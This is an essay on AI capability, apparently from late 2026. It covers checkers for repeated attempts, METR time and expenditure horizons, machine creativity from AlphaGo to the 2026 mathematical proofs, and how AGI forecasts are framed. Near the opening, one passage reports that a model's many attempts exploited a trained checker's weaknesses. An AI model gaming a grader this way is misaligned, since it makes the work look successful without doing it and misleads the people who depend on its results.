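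Extra attempts can be useless if the checker is poor. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. A thousand attempts will produce about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, and a million more would not change that ratio. Snell and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a checker on a public set of human ratings. Their model's many attempts soon included answers that exploited the checker's weaknesses, so they had to train it differently.

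Checking each step of an answer separately helps a great deal. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it gets the whole proof right about once in a million attempts. If a checker can approve each step before the model goes on, the model needs an average of two attempts per step, or 40 in total. How much extra thinking time a model needs to make up for less ability therefore depends on the checking as well as on the model.

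### New abilities or more reliable ones

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training that made o1 and its successors good at reasoning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with up to a few hundred attempts the originals caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly raised the odds of solutions the models could already produce.

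Other researchers soon challenged this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models did better. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. It could then apply longer sequences than it had practised.

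The evidence now suggests that short training on problems a model sometimes solves mainly makes it more reliable, while longer training, or training that makes it combine skills, can add new abilities. Common training methods compare several attempts at one problem, so the model learns nothing from that problem if every attempt fails. This helps explain why new abilities are harder to add. Outsiders can't compare the leading models before and after this training because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

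The difference between the two sides also shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose training raises the success rate on each of those 20 steps from 50% to 90%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but its chance of completing the whole proof rises from one in a million to about one in eight. Yue and colleagues could say that the original model was already capable of the proof. But it would have needed about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of completing it, so in a test with a few hundred attempts, the trained model's success would have looked like a new ability.

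### People and machines on larger budgets

In November 2024 METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a test of seven problems in AI research, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, which could be spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts, but their scores improved less with additional time.

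METR (2026) later proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people overtake an agent. It tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Based on estimates from two frequent contributors, each further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then let AI agents spend more than $10,000 on the same problem.

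GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even so, the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and for $3,000 people would have cut the time by about 1.2%. The estimates of human costs are rough, and METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments. More efficient agents would have achieved the same improvements for less, but METR doubts they would have improved much more.

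Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000, its owner can't run it twice and get twice the gain. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. For the first hour, a quick picker who can reach only the low branches gathers more than a slower one with a longer reach. Once the low apples are gone, a second quick picker can't reach the rest either. The people in the speedrun still had some quality, in the practical sense of the word, that these agents lacked.

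### What a time horizon measures

METR is best known for another measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks in programming and related fields, then recorded how often AI models completed the same tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the estimates for most of the models below. The last estimate comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits it to The Information.

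| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives the recent doubling time as about 3.6 months.

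METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The horizon is therefore not a measure of how long the model works or how fast it is. If Anthropic moved a model to chips that ran twice as fast, its horizon would stay the same. The number of problems doesn't affect the horizon either. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

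Horizons show a difference in quality between models. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so a short horizon mostly reflects what a model can't do, however long it runs. But a long horizon does not show superhuman quality, since people have to be able to finish the tasks.

Repeated runs support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, only one task in 64 would fail all six times. More attempts might still solve some of the failed tasks, because a task with a one-in-ten chance of success fails six times in a row about half the time. But a few more runs would solve far fewer tasks than they would if each run were an independent coin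 toss.

This matters because attempts are cheap. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. An employer could pay for about 33 attempts for the price of having an engineer do the task once. That would almost guarantee success if failures were random, but it helps much less if the model lacks something the task requires.

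### Doubts about the newest horizons

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. In its January task set, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that the human times exclude people who tried and failed, which may make the comparison unfair to AI.

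An agent also fails half the time at tasks as long as its 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human. On that assumption, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about 35 minutes.

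In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results, which used longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

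Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. The gap is large, since a horizon of a work week is more than ten times longer than the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete just under half the time. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need less background knowledge.

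OpenAI's figures also suggest that the kind of work affects agents' success more than its length does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. When tasks were twice as long, the success rate fell from 46% to 35%. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to about 21%.

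### How far longer thinking can go

In their report of June 2026, Genewein and colleagues judged that current models soon reach a plateau when given more computation for thinking, so longer thinking alone would not turn an AGI into a superintelligence. The speedrun results from the following month are consistent with this, since the best agents gained little from the last few thousand dollars. So is the growth in time horizons since then, because it comes from comparing new models with old ones, and each model can level off at a higher point than the one before. The best evidence against an early plateau comes from mathematics, where long runs by many agents produced some of the proofs of 2026.

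The amount of extra thinking time needed to make up for lower ability therefore varies enormously. It is small when a model already succeeds occasionally and a computer can recognise the success. Halving the chance of success per attempt doubles the number of attempts needed, on average. Because the chance of completing a long chain of steps can shrink exponentially with its length, the time needed soon becomes impractical unless someone can check the work along the way. Problems that need judgement may have no reliable checker. A company that built an AGI could probably improve its work by letting it run for a week, but on present evidence, running it for a year would not produce a superintelligence.

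This could change if models learn to use time better, as they did between PaLM 2 and o1. METR expects that the returns on spending more on agents will eventually stop shrinking faster than the returns on spending more on people. People would then not overtake agents at any budget, and METR would have to stop using the expenditure horizon as a measure.

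## From AlphaGo to the proofs of 2026: whether machines have new ideas

Long runs by many AI agents produced some of the mathematical proofs of 2026, but a long proof can come from applying familiar methods more patiently than anyone had before, without any new idea. An AGI that could do only this would be useful, but people could have had all of its ideas themselves. To tell the two cases apart, we need an account of what makes an idea new. The best-known is in the philosopher Margaret Boden's *The Creative Mind* (1990).

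### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. If a child works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the idea is new only to the child, because Greek mathematicians knew it over two thousand years ago. Boden then describes three ways people come up with new ideas.

A new idea can come from combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. It can also come from exploring an established way of thinking and finding something nobody had noticed, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Or it can come from changing one of the rules of a way of thinking, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got geometries in which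 the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees, a result that exploring Euclid's own geometry could not have produced.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transformation is itself a form of exploration, in which the thinker searches among sets of rules instead of among the ideas that one set allows. If he is right, a program that can search among rules can transform, and there is no sharp line between the two kinds of creativity for machines to cross. This counts against treating transformation as the only kind that matters, even though it sounds like the kind a superior mind would need.

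Combining known techniques can also be extremely hard. Suppose mathematicians know 10,000 techniques and a proof needs five of them in the right order. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try them all. Whoever finds the proof must have a very good sense of which techniques belong together, even though every one was already in a textbook.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players have used this type of move, called a shoulder hit, for centuries, but usually on the fourth line. On the fifth it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

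AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and its network estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play there. Its search favoured the move anyway. The European champion Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

In Boden's terms this was exploration, because the rules of Go and the aim of surrounding more territory stayed the same. One could call it a small transformation if the "way of thinking" consists of the habits by which professionals judge moves. But AlphaGo broke one of these habits only in a single position and did not replace it with a new principle. People can evidently find such moves too, though less often. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo's network had rated at about one in 10,000.

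Professional Go players learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players' decisions improved significantly. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' moves rather than understanding them.

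### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is better evidence about learning because it was trained without human games, so none of its knowledge of chess strategy came from people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to four top grandmasters.

The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes when it processes a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it had rejected, and looked for a pattern that was stronger throughout the selected line than in the rejected ones.

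Many such patterns are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They showed positions that illustrated a concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version choose better moves in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players and kept concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games.

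The grandmasters then solved a set of positions in which the best move depended on one of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally solved a new set. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

With only four grandmasters, the study can't rule out that practice alone explains some of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker network could learn from examples, so the study can show that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but not what share of them. Learning a few ideas also didn't make anyone play like AlphaZero, which has to weigh thousands of considerations against one another in every position.

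Even so, the result fits the view that people can understand much more than they can discover. People had studied chess for centuries without finding these concepts, but the grandmasters started to use them after seeing some examples.

### A third of the famous problems in six months

Go and chess have fixed rules, which leave little room for any kind of creativity except exploration. Mathematicians can invent new objects and new rules for them whenever they like, so mathematics is a better place to look for the other kinds.

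djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results from AI, mathematicians and machines resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than people resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every object of some kind, and a fast computer might find one by trying a great many objects, whereas a proof has to cover every object at once.

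Counterexamples made up about the same share of the largest single batch. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, from a list of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. They estimated that each result took between one and 20 million tokens. Three hours of ordinary computing per result is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents used in an earlier effort.

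We can use these figures to check roughly whether speed explains the results. Twenty million tokens are about 15 million words. Someone thinking aloud at a lecturer's pace for 40 hours a week would need about nine months to say that many. The model solved only about one problem in eleven, so if the failures used as many tokens as the successes, each solution took the equivalent of around eight years of talking. Specialists had collectively spent much longer than that on the best-known problems.

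So a faster version of one of those specialists probably would not have done as well. But words are a crude measure of thinking, and the model started with an advantage over any specialist because its training had covered most published mathematics.

### Known methods in unexpected places

That breadth of knowledge seems to explain much of what mathematicians found when they read the proofs. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative and says he was stunned.

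This is a clear case of combining, since the trick was Sauer's and only its use was new. But Sauer also repeats the folk wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place counts as creative for a person, it should also count for a machine.

In December 2025 Terence Tao suggested on Mastodon that AI was achieving "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. He meant an ability to solve many kinds of difficult problems by improvised means, which might include brute force or tricks from the training data. Tao compared the effect to a magic trick, which impresses us less once we know how it works. Sauer, who had invented the method used here, knew exactly how it worked and was still impressed.

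Another result looks less like reuse. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Points in a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Nobody could have found this counterexample by testing arrangements one at a time, because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit. The model needed a general construction and a proof that it worked.

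Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* collects reactions from prominent mathematicians, who saw the result as proof that AI could have original and ingenious ideas. Its later use also provides some evidence that does not depend on anyone's taste. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, people adapted the core of the proof within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Had the method been familiar, experts on the second conjecture would probably have tried it already.

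### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and much of the world's computing consists of multiplying matrices. The method students learn takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that an exponent of about 2.81 is enough, and later researchers slowly reduced it to about 2.37. Many expected the true limit to be 2.

OpenAI's October release included a matrix method with an exponent of 2.25. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, thought it might eventually matter more in practice than any other result in the release, though no one had found a case where it was faster on real computers. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier reported that month. When matrices double in size, the best possible method therefore takes about 4.8 times as many steps, compared with four times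 if the exponent were 2.

Search could contribute more to one half of this result than to the other. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices in 48 multiplications instead of 49 by repeatedly altering programs and keeping those that scored best. Search can find faster methods this way because it is easy to tell when a method is faster. But trying out methods, however many, cannot establish that no better one exists. That requires an argument about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

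The model also can't have taken its conclusion from the literature, where the favourite answer was 2. But a surprising conclusion may still follow from familiar techniques, so we can't tell from this alone which kind of creativity the result required. Outside researchers have re-proved the October half by themselves, which suggests that its ideas are within human reach.

### The Riemann hypothesis

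Tao's explanation of why mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis makes it almost a test for new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which he said mathematicians were fairly sure that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. In October he still thought the problem was beyond current AI and suggested 2050 for a proof, but one arrived 35 days later.

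The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes below any number x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. The size of the error depends on the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, and the hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on a certain line.

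In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x stays below x raised to some fixed power less than 1. Mathematicians call this the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had proved it before. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. By his account the proof combines existing ideas, possibly too many for a person to hold in mind at once.

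On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no readable version. Independent groups confirmed it the next day. Kevin Buzzard, who helped check it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

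*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages:

1. The proof puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers, which holds throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push one of these sums above the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there are no zeros there.
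3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either, and all of them must lie on it.

Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The first, which is the difficult one, descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which a function equals zero many times over at a single point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Claude's solution. It uses theta lifts, an established way to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For numbers near x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which would imitate one more repetition of the zero. For numbers near a trillion, the chain would have about a million lifts. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other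 mathematicians.

Alpöge contributed part of the idea. By his account, he directed the combination of two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new and shocking, and guided the work to the right place in the full problem. Claude pulled ahead only after that. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats Steven Strogatz's description of the pair as a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. That seems fair, although it understates Claude's part in choosing the direction.

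Of Tao's two possibilities, a new connection currently looks more likely than a new type of mathematics. The guide lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among the tools, all of which number theorists already had. But Keating's first impression was that the ingredients were completely different from those in the quasi-Riemann proof, and his Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. A chain that gets longer as the numbers get larger might also turn into a general method, and clever combinations often become new ways of thinking in this way.

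The proof's enormous length is a poor guide to how many ideas it contains. Within five days Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A human-readable account is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the problem to 13 statements in classical terms, but readers still have to rely on the Lean version for those statements. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the key arithmetic bound. So in early December people could explain nearly everything except the first stage, where any new concept would be.

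### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the possibility that today's models can only recombine human concepts.

A language model trained on everything people had written before Isaac Newton would know Johannes Kepler's rules for the orbits of planets and Galileo's for falling bodies, and it might apply both with unmatched precision. The worry is that it would never form the concept of a single force that governs both the moon and a falling apple. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write, and nobody in those texts used Newton's concept.

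Newton, however, developed new concepts from much the same material, so the barrier cannot be that old concepts never lead to new ones. In the narrow domain of chess, AlphaZero formed useful concepts by trial and error, without starting from human ones. Today's leading models also learn partly by trial and error, on problems with checkable answers, so they are no longer limited to predicting human text.

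In mathematics, it is not even clear what the barrier would be. Every definition in a Lean proof reduces to a handful of basic notions, so in a strict sense every mathematical concept is a combination of old ones. A concept is new because nobody had thought it worth defining before. Researchers could look for such concepts in the machine proofs by searching for definitions that appear in no earlier library or paper. If removing one makes the proof far longer, the model has probably found a useful new concept. Sernau's shortened version would be a natural place to try this.

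For now, the proofs of 2026 count against the stronger versions of the barrier, in which models can only rearrange ideas that people have already partly expressed. They are much weaker evidence that models can work out which concepts a field needs, because people chose the problems, often decades ago, and stated them exactly. Models look weaker on more open-ended work, such as the research tasks that Epoch AI and METR set.

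### General relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much more open-ended test. According to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

By 1911 most of the ingredients of general relativity existed. Einstein had published special relativity six years earlier, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces and its calculus. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein had also argued that the sun should bend starlight, though his figure that year was about half the correct one. He still needed four more years to complete the theory, and he needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to show him the geometry.

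The test could have a more informative outcome than pass or fail, even though so much was already available that someone might call any success mere combination. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström produced a theory that made gravity compatible with special relativity and kept its flat space and time. Einstein gave up that assumption and treated gravity as the curvature of space and time. A system that arrived at Nordström's theory would have explored the physics of 1911 very well, while one that arrived at Einstein's would have transformed it.

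Failure would be hard to interpret. A group at the University of Zurich has trained a small language model on about 80 billion tokens of text from before 1913, but the largest models learn from several hundred times as many. A model trained on so little text might fail because it was weak in general, rather than because machines can't form new concepts. Success would be much stronger evidence, as long as the training data contained nothing written after 1911.

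The proofs of 2026 are only a partial substitute for this test. A mathematician with the wrong idea finds out when the proof fails, which Lean can detect within minutes, but a physicist may have to wait for an eclipse to test an idea. Also, nobody in 1911 had posed the problem in a form that contained the answer, and most of the work of developing general relativity was deciding to treat gravity as geometry.

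The closest recent evidence from physics is modest. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a preprint of 25 November in which Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposes an approach to quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. The preprint deals with gravity in space without matter. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, at least 20 times as many as a typical result in OpenAI's October release. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says the attempt failed to produce a realistic theory.

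### Following a proof and finding it

Even if experts eventually understand every step of the Riemann proof and conclude that it uses only known methods, that would not show that they could have found it themselves. Similarly, the grandmasters' progress does not show that they would have discovered AlphaZero's concepts on their own. The proof could still be evidence of quality, whichever of Boden's three kinds of creativity it required.

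It is hard to establish afterwards what people would have done without machines. djbinder contrasts mathematics with Go, where players can keep competing however strong the machines become. A theorem stays proved, so nobody can now find out when mathematicians would have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided.

One clue is how close people already were to solving the same problems. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a different proof, and his draft already ran to more than 900 pages when Alpöge made his announcement. By his own account it still has many problems. If he repairs it, the machine's advantage on this question will look like speed. Similarly, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were already working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, when OpenAI solved it in September. Keating, on the other hand, never expected to see even the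 quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. At the pace of 1992 to 2025, people would have needed more than 34 years to solve the 32 problems on djbinder's list. That is a lead in speed if we still regard such a long delay as practical, and a lead in quality if we don't.

Other mathematicians can test whether the ideas are new by trying to use them, which is easier than finding out whether people would have had them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports on an open letter in which 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The work that followed the unit distance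 result is early evidence against this, but it is one case, and few of the other proofs have been available for more than two months.

Better explanations would help with both questions. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to new proofs. An explanation of why each step was natural to try would also let specialists judge whether they might have tried it themselves.

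An AI company could go further and run an experiment. When its model next solves a batch of open problems, the company could keep a random half of the proofs private for ten years, after publishing a digital fingerprint of each to show that it had them. If mathematicians working without AI solved most of those problems in the meantime, the model was mainly fast. The mathematicians would have a slight advantage, because it helps to know that a problem has a solution.

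## How forecasts state what kind of AGI they expect

A forecast of AGI usually consists of a date and a probability. Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may still disagree widely about what will happen in 2031, because one imagines a cheap, reliable office worker and the other a machine that solves in a week problems that physicists couldn't solve in a century. Some forecasters say which kind of AGI they mean, but most of them describe only some of its characteristics.

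### What researchers expect after human-level machines

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people and what will happen next. They define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than AGI, since a typical person could do only a small share of the world's jobs well.

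Respondents then have to assume that such machines will exist at some point. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks how likely it is that there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median answer for two years was 10% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For thirty years, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

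The question explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so these may not be forecasts of quality. A machine lawyer would count if it was only as good as a human one but cost a penny an hour, or if it charged the usual fee but won cases no human could win. The first would change the world because so many could be put to work, and the second because of its ability. Nobody can tell from a median of 60% which of them the respondents had in mind.

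In the same part of the survey, the median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty. Both figures are higher than those for vastly better machines. This makes sense if many respondents think that a large number of fast, merely competent machines would be enough to speed up technology. But some may have been put off by the words "all professions". Also, only about 300 people answered these questions in 2023.

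The researchers' dates have changed much more than their answers about what comes next. The table shows the years by which they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The first three rows come from the journal version of the study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey.

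| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which these researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 14 years closer, but the median chance they gave of vastly better machines two years after that date stayed at 10%. The date alone would therefore have been a poor guide to what they expected of the machines.

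The gap between the two columns is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but suggest that some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations. If so, they were forecasting two machines of different breadth, one that does desk work and one that can also do physical work. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Forecasts also varied by region. In the first survey, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

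The researchers also misjudged which abilities would come first. In autumn 2023 they expected AI to have an even chance of being able to wire a new house in 17 years, and of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, in 27. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. Electricians still wire houses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. AI experts had expected too little progress, superforecasters even less, and only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The newest survey was answered before any of that progress, so its dates are probably too late.

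Questions about consequences are more useful when they start from a more specific event than the arrival of AGI. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey, asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments. The sample of 18 people was only large enough to test the method.

### Ngo's two numbers

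Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a more exact definition of "human level" in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to be good at tasks such as answering questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI could sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI could supervise a large project or write a big piece of software. Ngo adds a second number, n, to compare a system with groups of n experts who work together for time t.

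Forecasts that specify a task length t are clearly better than those that give only a date. Ngo's standard applies to most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's time horizons mostly cover software. Forecasters can still use t for a single field. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

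Ngo deliberately left computing power out of the rating, including how many copies of the system run and for how long. He expected that the hard part would usually be getting a system to do the task at all, and that such a system would need only a tiny share of the world's computers. But very different systems can therefore get the same rating. Suppose three systems can each do what 100 experts do in a year. One is a little over 100 copies that work much as the experts would. Another is a single mind that thinks a bit more than 100 times as fast as an expert. The third thinks at an ordinary pace but notices what the experts miss.

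The three systems would perform differently on a problem that takes any expert 50 years because each step depends on the one before. The copies would still need about 50 years, and the fast mind would need about six months. The third system might need a week or might never solve it, since its rating on other tasks is of little use in predicting which ideas it will have.

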